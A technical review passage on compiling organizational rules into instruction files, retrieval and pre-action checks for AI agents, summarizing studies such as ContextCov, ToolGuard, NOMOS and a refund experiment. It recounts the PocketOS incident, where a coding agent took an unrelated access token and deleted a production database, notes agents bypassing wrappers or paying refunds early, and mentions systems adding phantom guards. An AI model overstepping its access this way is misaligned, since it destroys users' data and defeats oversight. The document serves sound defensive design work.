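Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* with four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard set of bugs from popular Python projects, which have no instruction files. They also built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file, and, on the new benchmark, with the developers' file.

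| Tasks and file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, model-generated | −0.5% | +20% |
| New benchmark, model-generated | −2% | +23% |
| New benchmark, developer-written | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant. The difference between developer-written and model-generated files was, though only just (p = 0.038).

The files did affect how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains much of the added cost. Overviews of the repository, which most of the generated files contained, didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs and can't already find in the project's documentation.

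The result matters less for operational norms because success meant passing functional tests, which don't fail when an agent migrates a table at 18:40 or forgets to tell the on-call lead. But the cost applies to every rule, so an extractor that fills an instruction file with things a competent agent would do anyway makes every task more expensive for no gain.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

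In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report while following up to 500 instructions, each requiring a specific word. With all 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%. The strongest models were nearly flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. At 150 to 200 instructions, models missed later ones noticeably more often than earlier ones.

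These models are now old, and including a word is much easier to define than following an operational norm. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Even the best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of the instructions.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes this research and adds a stricter measurement. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text, so a program can check every replacement and no rule affects another. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow about half as many. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a current one.

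Another experiment, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, as well as their format and place in the prompt. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules nearly every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or placement.

That sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each of 80 rules 94% of the time, independently of the others, the share of answers that follow all of them is

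0.94⁸⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. An agent restarting a replica doesn't need to satisfy 80 rules at once either, because most of them won't apply. But it does have to pick out the two or three that do, and for a dangerous act what counts is the compliance rate for that one rule.

How researchers measure compliance also changes the result considerably. In Harada and colleagues' study of ten simultaneous instructions, 65.7% of answers met all ten when a model was the judge, but only 21.3% did when a program checked them. A team that tests its instruction file with a model as judge may therefore overestimate how often its agent follows the file.

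### Prohibitions in long sessions

An agent may read a rule at the start of a session and act on it hours later. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following such rules. Twelve models worked through a scripted investigation of a server fault. In turn 2, the user told each model to read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed postmortem, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

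Gamage has results for individual rules from only four of the models. This table shows how often two of them complied, in 30 runs at each point.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turns 5 → 16 → 25 | Qwen 3.5, turns 5 → 16 → 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% → 33% → 20% | 60% → 27% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 77% → 53% | 100% → 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 97% → 100% | 100% → 97% → 100% |
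| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |
| End with a set tag | 100% → 93% → 100% | 47% → 40% → 33% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. The ban on bullet points clearly faded in Mistral and Qwen, as did the ban on code blocks in Mistral. The other prohibitions mostly held, while Qwen often left out the required closing tag. The third model's results were erratic, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, almost never broke any rule. Most of the effect therefore comes from the ban on bullet points, which models habitually use when they write a postmortem.

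A prohibition of that kind might be fragile because avoiding a bullet point leaves no visible example for the model to copy, while a single lapse leaves an example of the wrong behavior. Each time the model includes the incident number, by contrast, it adds a correct example to the conversation. Gamage prefers a different explanation, that the model attends less to the policy file as text accumulates, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two.

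How the rules reached the model may also matter. The models used a tool to read them from a file, and tool output has lower priority than direct instructions, as in Xu and Wu's experiment. Rules might last longer in a file that the agent software loads as an instruction.

Other results are mixed. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which models had to follow formatting rules while solving increasingly hard problems, and their compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. In SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations, compliance fell from the first turn to the last by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. Models may therefore follow rules of every kind less reliably over a long session, and it is too early to say that compliance is always worse for prohibitions.

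Nobody has shown that models gradually stop following "never delete a production database" as they do a ban on bullet points. Even without a rule, models probably have a much stronger tendency to avoid deleting a production database than to avoid bullet points. The rules most at risk of being dropped are more likely to be local bans on actions that are normal elsewhere, such as restarting a replica by hand.

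Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model. A 2024 test provides some independent support for repetition. When requirements were scattered through a conversation, repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. For an agent, repeating a rule is probably most useful just before the action it governs. For example, software that recognizes a migration command could show the agent the evening rule before running the command.

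### Finding the rules that apply

If a model can only attend to a limited number of rules, something has to select them. The usual method is *similarity search*. A model converts every stored rule into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the task description. The program then computes

similarity(t, r) = (t · r) / (‖t‖ ‖r‖)

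for the task vector t and each rule vector r, and gives the agent the few rules with the highest scores.

Suppose an agent at the shop receives this ticket at 18:30: "Shoppers can't combine two vouchers." The fix needs a new column in the orders table, and adding one is a migration. The relevant rule is "Don't migrate orders during the evening rush", which shares no words with the ticket. Similarity search can match synonyms, so it would probably find a rule about "discount codes", but vouchers and evening migrations aren't similar in meaning. Only the time and the way this shop stores its data connect them, and the ticket mentions neither. The search would probably return rules about vouchers and refunds, and the agent would have no reason to suspect that a rule was missing.

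*Task-aligned retrieval* instead compares the rules with what the task will involve. The agent first drafts a plan. A program or a model then lists the acts, systems and times in that plan (here "migrate", "orders" and "18:30") and compares them with the scope and condition fields of the norm records. The evening rule now matches on all three. This only works if the plan is right. Agents often change their plans halfway through, so the program should repeat the search before any act with serious consequences. The method also depends on good norm records, because a rule with an empty scope field will match everything or nothing.

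The organizational memory that Kirchdorfer and colleagues built for purchasing suits this kind of search because it stores each rule's conditions separately from its requirements. In their invoice example, a search for "price deviation" finds only the general procedure. To find the stricter policy on medical equipment, a program also has to consider what the company is buying.

Better retrieval can't prevent the remaining false blocks in the test, because the agent received the overly broad rule and obeyed it. The test also used only 11 rules, which would easily fit in a prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well retrieval can choose the right rule from hundreds.

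An organization can also combine retrieval with an instruction file, loading a handful of rules in every session and retrieving the rest. A rule belongs in the file if failing to retrieve it once would do serious harm, even if it rarely applies.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Somebody had created the token to manage web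 domains, but it allowed every operation on the account. The agent then deleted the volume, which held the live data, with a single command that required no confirmation.

The backups appeared to be gone too, and PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. But Railway kept separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

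Crane quotes two rules the agent had been given, which were never to guess and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Both come from the agent's explanation after the deletion, but Crane says they are consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and the project's rules.

Neither rule mentions databases or volumes. The second rule is about Git, which manages versions of source code, so read literally it doesn't cover what the agent did. The reason for the rule obviously applies, though, and a sensible colleague would have seen that. The rule against guessing also applies, but it is so general that an agent can follow it only if it realizes it is guessing.

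The agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, which isn't wholly reliable. A model asked why it did something gives a plausible explanation, whether or not it is the real cause. But if the explanation is right, even the rule "never delete a production volume" might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent was treating the volume as part of staging. A rule against deleting any volume without asking would have been more likely to prevent it.

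Crane blames Railway as well as Cursor, arguing that a system prompt is only advice and that the systems that carry out commands should enforce the rules. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the agent had used an old interface that lacked the company's usual delay on deletions, and that Railway had since added the delay, which works regardless of what the agent believes about the volume.

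### Which rules to leave as text

Some norms, such as "Avoid risky changes at busy times", can only be given as text because no simple program can judge what is risky. Preferences, such as favoring several small migrations over one large one, also belong in text because a good agent should sometimes set them aside.

The reason for a rule may be the most valuable thing to write down. If the evening rule includes its reason (a lock on the orders table stops customers from paying), an agent can recognize that a bulk correction could be as dangerous as a migration. It can also see when the rule no longer serves a purpose and ask someone about it.

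Written rules are not enough when a single violation can cause serious harm, because even an agent that follows a rule 99% of the time is likely to break it eventually. A reviewer will notice a missing changelog entry and add it, but to protect live data the organization needs something that stops the delete command, such as a token without permission to delete. The organization should still explain the restriction to the agent, because an agent that meets an unexplained obstacle may look for a way around it, as the one at PocketOS did when its credentials failed.

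## Compiling rules into checks on an agent's actions

A check runs outside the model, usually just before the agent's software executes a command or calls a tool, and either allows the action or returns an error. It can therefore stop a dangerous command even if the agent has overlooked the rule against it or misjudged the situation, as the PocketOS agent apparently did. But someone first has to turn a sentence written for people into conditions that a program can test, and the program will enforce those conditions even if they are badly chosen.

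### From an instruction file to a check

The *ContextCov* system compiles instruction files into checks. It first determines the scope of each line from the headings above it. Suppose the line "Use pytest" (pytest is a Python testing tool) appears under the heading "Backend" and the subheading "Testing". Taken alone, the line would also cover the frontend, so ContextCov stores it with its *heading path*, Backend > Testing. A language model then uses the path to rewrite the line as a standalone rule: "For backend testing, use the pytest framework for all unit and integration tests."

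The rewritten rule keeps the scope but adds "all unit and integration tests", which was not in the file. If a few old backend tests use another tool, the rule is already too broad before anyone writes any code.

A model then sorts each rule into one of four groups, according to how a program could test it:

- **Commands.** The check inspects a command and its arguments. One rule from the code editor VS Code forbids `npm run compile`.
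- **Source code.** The check parses the changed files and searches for a forbidden pattern, such as unnecessary parentheses around a function's only parameter.
- **Architecture.** The check looks at where files are and which files import which others, and reports a misplaced file or a forbidden connection.
- **Judgment.** Another VS Code rule says that one component must not use a second component's storage keys to change it. No simple program can tell whose keys they are or why the code uses them, so a model reads the change and gives an opinion.

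For the first three groups, a coding agent writes the check in Python and tries it on samples from the repository. Developers can read and edit the check before using it.

ContextCov intercepts commands by putting a folder of small wrapper scripts first in the list of places the system looks for programs. When an agent types `npm`, the system finds the wrapper first. The wrapper runs the relevant checks, then either passes the command on to the real npm or stops it and prints the rule, along with what to do instead. The other checks run on the agent's edits before it finishes.

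The wrapper protects against mistakes by well-meaning agents, but an agent that called npm by its full path would bypass it. For a rule about the orders table, it is safer to put the check in the database, because every migration has to go through the database, whichever command started it.

### The strict reading of "Use pnpm"

Npm, pnpm, yarn and bun all install JavaScript packages. ContextCov turns the line "Use pnpm" into a check that blocks the other three everywhere in the project. The paper acknowledges that a person might read the line more narrowly, and that the developer may have meant only one folder. It defends the strict reading on the grounds that developers can correct a false block by clarifying the instruction file or marking an exception, while missed violations accumulate unnoticed.

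But npm is also commonly used to install pnpm, so on a new machine the check could stop an agent from getting the program that the rule requires. The paper suggests that the agent could propose a clearer rule. This is useful as long as a person decides whether to accept it, since otherwise an agent could remove a restriction because it was in the way.

### Results on 300 tasks

The evaluation used 300 tasks from 12 Python repositories. These tasks predate instruction files, so a model generated a file for each repository from its contribution guides, settings for code checkers and automated workflows. ContextCov turned the 12 files into 788 checks. An agent running GPT-5.2 attempted every task in three setups: with the file alone, with a second model criticizing its work against the file, and with ContextCov's checks. The critic and the checks could each give up to five rounds of feedback.

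| | File alone | File and model critic | File and ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final patches without a violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues resolved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because ContextCov's own checks did the scoring and only the agent in the last column had received feedback from them. When the critic scored the same patches, 29.2% of those made with the file alone and 30.1% of those made with ContextCov had no violations, which is practically no difference. The critic's own patches did best, at 50.3%. The paper gives the same count (151 clean patches) and the same average number of violations (1.01) for the critic's patches under both methods of scoring. That would be an odd coincidence, so one of the two results may be a copying error.

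The second row doesn't have this problem, since the benchmark's functional tests determined which issues the agent had resolved. The gain over the file alone is 13 tasks (p = 0.031), but that p-value isn't corrected for the three comparisons made. It seems the checks probably didn't harm the agent's ordinary work, but the evidence that they improved it is weaker.

ContextCov ran the checks on the repositories' existing code, where they flagged 5,435 possible violations. People examined 384 of these flags and judged 82.8% correct. A model had written the instruction files to contain explicit rules, so files that developers write in a hurry are probably harder to compile, and norms inferred from a postmortem are probably harder still.

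### Code that runs before a tool call

Agents in customer service act through a fixed set of tools, such as one that cancels a reservation, so a check can be attached to each tool. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, an IBM system that builds these checks from company policies. A model first finds the policy sentences that apply to each tool. For cancellations, these sentences allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking, require travel insurance for cheap tickets after that, and require the customer's explicit confirmation. The model then invents requests that obey or break each rule and turns them into tests. A second step writes guard code and revises it until the tests pass or the attempts run out. The finished guard can read the tool call and the conversation, and can look up facts such as the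 number of free seats.

In a test with an airline's policy and 14 tools, the best model for finding the relevant policy sentences had a precision of 0.88 and a coverage of 0.77. Guards built from its output passed 75% of a separate set of 61 handwritten tests, compared with 82% for guards built from a hand-made list of sentences. Zwerdling and colleagues then ran an agent on 22 tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks in which all ten attempts succeeded from 22.7% to 50.0%.

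These tasks are a poor measure of false blocks, because a guard that refused too much would lose few points on them. The handwritten tests suggest that false blocks matter, since the guards failed more often on legitimate requests than on forbidden ones, usually because of errors in the generated code. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents ToolGuard as an optional component for people who build agents with Langflow.

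*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) looks more closely at what goes wrong when a program enforces extracted rules literally. A model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. This included the two tools that look up a user to log them in, so no conversation could have got past that point. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for tools that only read data, so the agent would have had to ask permission to check a flight's status. Other rules depended on information that the tool never receives.

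Such defects affected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. NOMOS finds them without a language model by comparing each rule with the list of tools, their inputs, and a table of which tools can satisfy each condition. For example, it removes the login tools from the login rule and keeps the rest.

This kind of comparison can't detect a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. For a phone company, the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The researchers found the error when they applied the rule to recorded conversations and it blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

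With the repaired rules in force, the share of data-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer, with no drop in the agent's success rate. The airline's starting figure is 36.8% if its policy is read as letting one customer confirmation cover several changes.

Mathematical proof can give stronger guarantees about a check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves in the language Lean that every call the guard admits uses an approved tool, has permission for each of its effects, and carries a fresh confirmation if it needs approval. But no theorem can show that the team actually expects confirmation for those calls, because that is a fact about the team.

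### Models as guards

Some rules are too vague for code, so other systems have a language model make the decision. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) starts from design documents and source code for two of a company's applications, one for human resources and one for security. A model extracts rules about which inputs and outputs are acceptable and adds examples. These become the prompt for a second model, which classifies each message so that the system can allow it, block it or raise an alert.

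Extraction was the weak step. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human resources application, and only 19.4% for the other one. GPT-4o then classified 70% to 73% of inputs correctly. Both models are old, and current ones would surely do better. But a better model won't solve a problem in the policy itself, which allows "Update my address on Workday" and blocks "My address is 21 Victoria St" because the second contains personal data, so an employee can ask for a change of address but can't give the new one.

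Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, combine a model with logic. Their system translates policy documents into logical rules and groups them by the actions they govern. When an agent proposes an action, a guard model gathers the facts each rule needs, and a program tests the rules. Each rule also has a weight, learned from examples of safe and unsafe behavior, so that an inaccurate rule can count for less. The probability of taking the action, given the facts, is

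P(act) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

where A is the total weight of the rules that acting would obey and B is the total for not acting. The guard allows the action if P(act) − P(not act) is at least a chosen threshold.

Suppose the runbook's rule to restart the lagging replica on the shop's managed cluster has weight 1, and the decision record's rule against restarting it has weight 2. Then P(act) = e/(e + e²) ≈ 0.27, P(act) − P(not act) is about −0.46, and with a threshold of zero the guard blocks the restart. The weights resolve the conflict without an explicit priority, which is convenient when nobody knows how reliable a rule is. The method is a poor fit for a rule that must always hold, because two weaker opposing rules could together outweigh it.

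On the project's own benchmark, the guard identified 90.1% of the violated rules and raised false alarms in 4.8% of safe cases. It did less well when it supervised a working web agent. The share of successful tasks that also complied with policy rose from 67.9% to 80.5% on a maps site and from 22.8% to 50.7% on GitLab, a site for managing code. About half of the successful GitLab tasks therefore still broke a rule. The guard took about half a minute per benchmark case, while NOMOS takes microseconds per decision.

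A guard model can also accept false claims from the agent it checks. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which has a model read the whole conversation before each change, the guard accepted an agent's claim that a gift card with $200 on it would cover a $192 charge, but the booking system refused the payment because the balance was too low. In another case, the guard rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" as a confirmation because it required one exact word. NOMOS avoids the first kind of error by taking facts only from tool results and the user's messages. This seems a sensible precaution for any check, since an agent about to make a mistake is usually working from wrong information that makes the action look acceptable.

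### Checking a plan before anyone acts

In some organizations, an agent only proposes actions and a person carries them out, so the check can examine the whole plan. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models draft responses to 200 real security incidents at a financial institution, choosing from five actions. Two of the rules require approval, one for restoring a computer to service and one for disconnecting it from the network.

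Adding the rules to the prompt had opposite effects on the two models. The share of plans with a violation fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Barbieri and colleagues don't explain the rise. Perhaps naming the restricted actions made the model more likely to include them in its plans.

A fixed program then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans. Barbieri and colleagues report that no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken. However, 431 of the removed actions were restorations, and the analysts' records contain no restorations, so removing them could not have lowered the score. The program can also insert missing steps and correct their order, but no plan in the main experiment triggered those rules.

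Whether the program should remove the action is also debatable. A plan to restore a computer once a manager approves may be what the analyst needs to see. The program has a second mode that keeps the action and marks it as waiting for approval. In that mode, the plans resembled the analysts' own work less closely, but the program did not remove any suggestion before a person had seen it.

### Guidance and enforcement in the refund experiment

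*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet et al., 2026) compares giving agents a policy to read with also enforcing it. In the test scenario, a business customer demands a refund after an outage. The company's policy requires the agent to check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and, if the customer declines, offer a 50% credit. The agent may pay a refund, of at most $500, only after these steps. Every agent could read the policy, and in some setups a guard also refused any refund until the ticket and both offers were on record. Six models each made five attempts per setup.

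| Setup | Refund paid too early | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|
| All tools available, policy text only | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All tools available, with guard | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Several specialist agents, policy text only | 18 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Skilder, policy text only | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Skilder, with guard | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Skilder, a product of the company that ran the study, gives an agent the tools and instructions for one role at a time. The experiment used a simulation of Skilder.

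The zeros follow from the design, since the guard refuses exactly the refunds that count as too early. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. The guard stopped a refund in 20 attempts. In 14 of them the agent completed the missing steps and paid a valid refund, and in the other six it never recovered. A refusal message should therefore include what is missing and what to do next, as ContextCov's messages do.

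In a second test, a customer asked for a $1,200 refund, which the agent should have passed to someone with more authority. Skilder's limit of $500 per refund held in all 60 attempts, but the check did not enforce the norm of escalating such requests. In nine attempts, the agent paid $500 even though the customer had not agreed to a smaller sum.

An agent can also stay within a limit at each step but exceed it overall. If purchases above €5,000 need approval, two €3,000 orders from the same supplier will both pass. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) lists such sums among the ways a workflow can break a policy even though every step complies. A check can prevent this by keeping a running total, but its author has to think of including one.

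Omissions are harder to catch because ToolGuard runs only when an agent calls a tool. At the shop, a check can refuse a migration until the agent has told the on-call lead, but no check runs if the replica falls behind and the agent does nothing. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses omissions by tracking the steps that each open request still needs and prompting the agent to take them.

### The evening rule as a check

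Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes writing each norm as a *control tuple* before anyone programs it:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here is the shop's evening rule in that form.

| Element | Entry for the evening rule |
|---|---|
| Actor (a) | Any AI agent |
| Action (x) | Migrate |
| Resource (r) | The orders table |
| Precondition (φ) | The migration avoids the evening rush, or the on-call lead has approved it |
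| Decision (δ) | Allow if the precondition holds, otherwise escalate |
| Evidence (ε) | A log of the call, the time and the lead's answer |
| Owner (o) | The database owner |

Most of these fields are already in the norm record. The new ones are the decision, which Koch limits to allow, deny, escalate, log only or rewrite, the evidence that the check must record, and the person responsible for it. Koch offers no experiment but gives three criteria for choosing which norms to turn into checks. The harm should be one that has to be prevented in advance, the program should be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, and applying the rule should require little judgment. "Only approved suppliers may receive orders" meets all three criteria. Regular audits are better suited to a rule like "Supplier rankings should be fair", which does not meet them all.

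The evening rule meets them only in part. In pseudocode, the check could look like this:

```
RUSH = 18:00 to 21:00, shop time     # the team must supply the hours

check(call):
    if call is not a migration:                        allow
    if call lists its tables, and orders is not one:   allow
    if the table is on the managed cluster:            allow   # once tested
    if call has a cutoff time, and the period from
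       now until the cutoff is outside RUSH:           allow
    if the on-call lead has approved this call:        allow
    otherwise:  escalate to the on-call lead
                "This may lock orders and stop customers from paying."
```

The database will cancel the migration at the cutoff time if it hasn't finished. Without a cutoff, a migration that starts at 17:55 would pass a check of the start time alone, but could still lock the table during the rush. The agent could estimate how long the migration will take, but the check would then depend on the agent's opinion.

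After the first line, the check allows a migration only if it can confirm a fact that permits it. If the call doesn't list its tables, the check continues to the last step and asks the lead. Yu, Kim and Choi recommend writing approval rules this way because a rule such as "block if the table is orders" would let the migration through whenever the call didn't name the table.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Can a program decide? |
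|---|---|---|
| Is this a migration? | The call, unless a script hides the command | Usually |
| Does it affect the orders table? | The call | Yes, if it lists the tables |
| Does it overlap the rush? | The clock, the cutoff time and the team's chosen hours | Yes |
| Is the table on the managed cluster? | The inventory of systems | Yes, if the inventory is current |
| Is this an emergency? | Whoever knows what is at stake | No |

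Suppose the disk is filling up at 19:00, and a migration would free some space. A program can read how full the disk is, but the on-call lead should decide whether eleven minutes without checkout is better than risking a full disk at 20:00. The check can attach the disk reading to its request. It shouldn't accept the agent's word that there is an emergency, or an incident ticket the agent opened itself.

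A second model could also answer the question. *Think Before You Act* (2026) divides policies between code, which computes dates, amounts and counts from the records, and a model, which answers yes-or-no questions about matters such as what the user intended. Its compiler is instructed not to treat a condition as ruled out just because nobody has discussed it, which is worth copying. The system also discards any question on which the model confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of sample calls, on the assumption that the question is too hard to answer from the evidence. That assumption can be wrong, because agents may break a correct rule often. In the NOMOS experiment, an unguarded agent broke the airline's policy in most of its data-changing calls, so a filter like this could discard a correct rule.

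### When to block, warn or escalate

A program that detects a possible breach can refuse the action, let it continue with a warning, or stop it until a person decides. Suppose a flag is correct with probability *p*. Let *H* be the harm of letting a real violation through and *F* the cost of blocking a legitimate action. Blocking is better than doing nothing if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*

If ContextCov's sampled precision of 82.8% held for an agent's actions, about 4.8 flags would be correct for every false one, and blocking would do more good than harm unless a false block did nearly five times as much harm as a missed violation. A false block could easily do that much harm for a style rule, since a reviewer can fix the style in seconds while a blocked agent may abandon the task. Blocking a deletion of live data can be justified even if the flag is usually wrong.

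| Response | Suits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Clear facts, serious harm and no exception an agent should decide on | An agent deletes a production volume |
| Escalate | Serious harm, but with legitimate exceptions that a program can't recognize | A migration of orders at 18:40 |
| Warn | A doubtful flag and a mistake that is easy to undo | Code that may use another component's storage keys |
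| Log only | A norm that may be just a habit | A deployment in the afternoon, when the team usually deploys in the morning |

The strength field of the norm record is a good first guide to whether a check should block an action or only warn about it. A recommendation shouldn't become a block just because a program can detect violations of it. ContextCov applies a similar principle to uncertain flags by having its model-judged rules produce only warnings.

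*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses five levels of response to a call, from letting it pass to blocking it, including modifying it. Modifying a call suits mechanical corrections, such as adding a missing cutoff time to a migration, but is riskier when it changes what the action achieves. For example, a program that reduced a $1,200 refund to $500 would make the same mistake as the agents in the refund experiment.

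*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a form of escalation in which the system scans the code an agent has written, pauses if the code contains a sensitive tool, and resumes after a person approves. An approval should cover one specific call and expire once the agent has used it. In NOMOS, an agent whose approved change fails has to ask again before retrying, because the retry may differ from what the person approved.

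If nobody answers the request, an ordinary migration can wait, as it can when two rules conflict. If the disk is filling up, the request should go to a second person after a few minutes.

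## Testing and approving a rule before it binds an agent

When RepoNorm accepts a norm, the norm is correct about 86% of the time. That may sound good enough, but several rules often govern the same action. If five extracted rules apply, and each is correct or faulty independently of the others, the chance that all five are correct is

0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47

So more than half of such actions would meet at least one faulty rule. Precision would have to be about 99% for an action to have a 95% chance of meeting no faulty rules.

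Errors are not independent, because an extractor that misreads one passage of a runbook may get several rules wrong at once. Faulty rules therefore probably cluster on certain systems. The average chance of avoiding them would then be higher than 47%, but work on those systems would run into more of them. RepoNorm's precision counts a norm as wrong if any field is inaccurate, but many such errors never block a legitimate action. For example, a badly worded exception matters only when that exception applies.

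### Tracing a rule to its source

The easiest test is to require an exact quotation for every rule and have a program search for it in the document. This catches rules that a model has made up. *Phantom Guardrails* (2026) shows this risk in self-improving agent systems that add guards against failures that never happened, even though their instructions give them the option of proposing none.

A rule can cite a real quotation that doesn't support it. In the pytest example from He and colleagues, a rule about all tests could quote a line that covers only new tests. When a norm is inferred from a postmortem, the quotation is only one piece of evidence, and someone has to judge whether it is enough. Checking that the quotation is real will also pass any rule that accurately quotes an expired document.

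### Running the rule on past actions

A *back-test* applies the rule to past actions that the team considers legitimate and counts the false blocks. NOMOS's backwards rule about overdue phone bills failed this test immediately. The ban on all evening writes to the shop's orders table would also fail, because it would have stopped thousands of harmless corrections.

The narrower ban on evening migrations would have blocked three of the 48 past migrations. One of the three drew an objection and the other two drew no comment. A program can count these blocks, but a person has to decide whether the two migrations without comment were legitimate or only escaped objection by luck.

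Even if a rule blocks none of *n* legitimate past actions, its true rate of false blocks could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 actions without a false block, the rate could be 1%, which would mean two false blocks a night if there are 200 corrections to orders each evening. Testing on past actions also can't show whether the rule would block legitimate work of a kind the team has never done before.

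*VEPA* (2026), a system that updates an agent's guardrails as it runs, back-tests each change against earlier correct decisions and looks for cases where two rules demand opposite decisions. Evidence is mixed on whether gating changes this way helps. *Trace2Policy* (2026) derives decision rules from experts' past work, including decisions about waybills (shipping documents). Its developers adopted one redesign of the rules on intuition, without a back-test, and benchmark scores fell by 9 to 11 percentage points. But on 139 new waybills, an automatic gate made no difference to the choice of action and lowered accuracy on categories by about 5 points, so they switched it off. The gate may have rejected useful changes because they failed on a few odd cases. It seems safer to send a rule that fails a back-test to a person than to discard it.

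### Replaying the incident

If a rule comes from a failure, someone can replay the failure with the rule in force. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action*, built this test into ALMOND, a system for controlling satellite networks. In their simulation of 350 satellites, an ordinary controller completed as few as 55% of handovers above 70° north. (A handover passes a user's connection from one satellite to the next.) ALMOND looks for the missing rule in four steps:

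1. It takes the worst 5% of runs and describes each one in words.
2. A language model proposes a rule that would have prevented the failures, such as a penalty for preparing a handover less than 10 seconds ahead when the satellite is low in the sky.
3. The program replays the failed runs with the rule in force. It accepts the rule only if success improves by at least 5% and delays stay within a limit. Otherwise the model sees the counterexample and tries again.
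4. The program stores the accepted rule with a version and a date, and retracts it if later deployments contradict it.

The rule it found was to prepare handovers about 10 to 12 seconds ahead at low elevations, and success in the Arctic rose above 90%. Xu and colleagues tested all this only in simulation and report no results on retracting rules.

The 5% threshold is less strict than it looks. Runs fall among the worst 5% partly by chance, so some would probably go better a second time without any new rule. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, accounts for this by replaying the failure once with a changed action and once with the original action as a placebo. It lets the agent continue afresh each time and counts only the difference between the two results.

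Testing a rule also requires enough replays to distinguish a real improvement from luck. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (2026), an automatic gate rejected a rule that had raised success from 1 run in 20 to 2 in 20. The paper counts the rejection as one of two errors that make its learned rules unready for deployment. But one extra success in 20 could easily be luck, even though the gain of five percentage points is enough to pass a threshold like ALMOND's.

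Replay has a bigger weakness for operational rules, because a rule can pass even if it forbids too much. All eight candidate rules from the orders incident forbid the migration at 18:40, so all eight would pass, including the ban on every write to any table. ALMOND's limit on delays gives some protection against rules that prevent failure by preventing work, and a back-test gives more. Testing on failures that weren't used to write the rule also helps. *AgentGuard* (2026) builds its guardrails from 461 records of failures by coding agents and tests them on 100 separate tasks, which also include legitimate work that the agent should finish.

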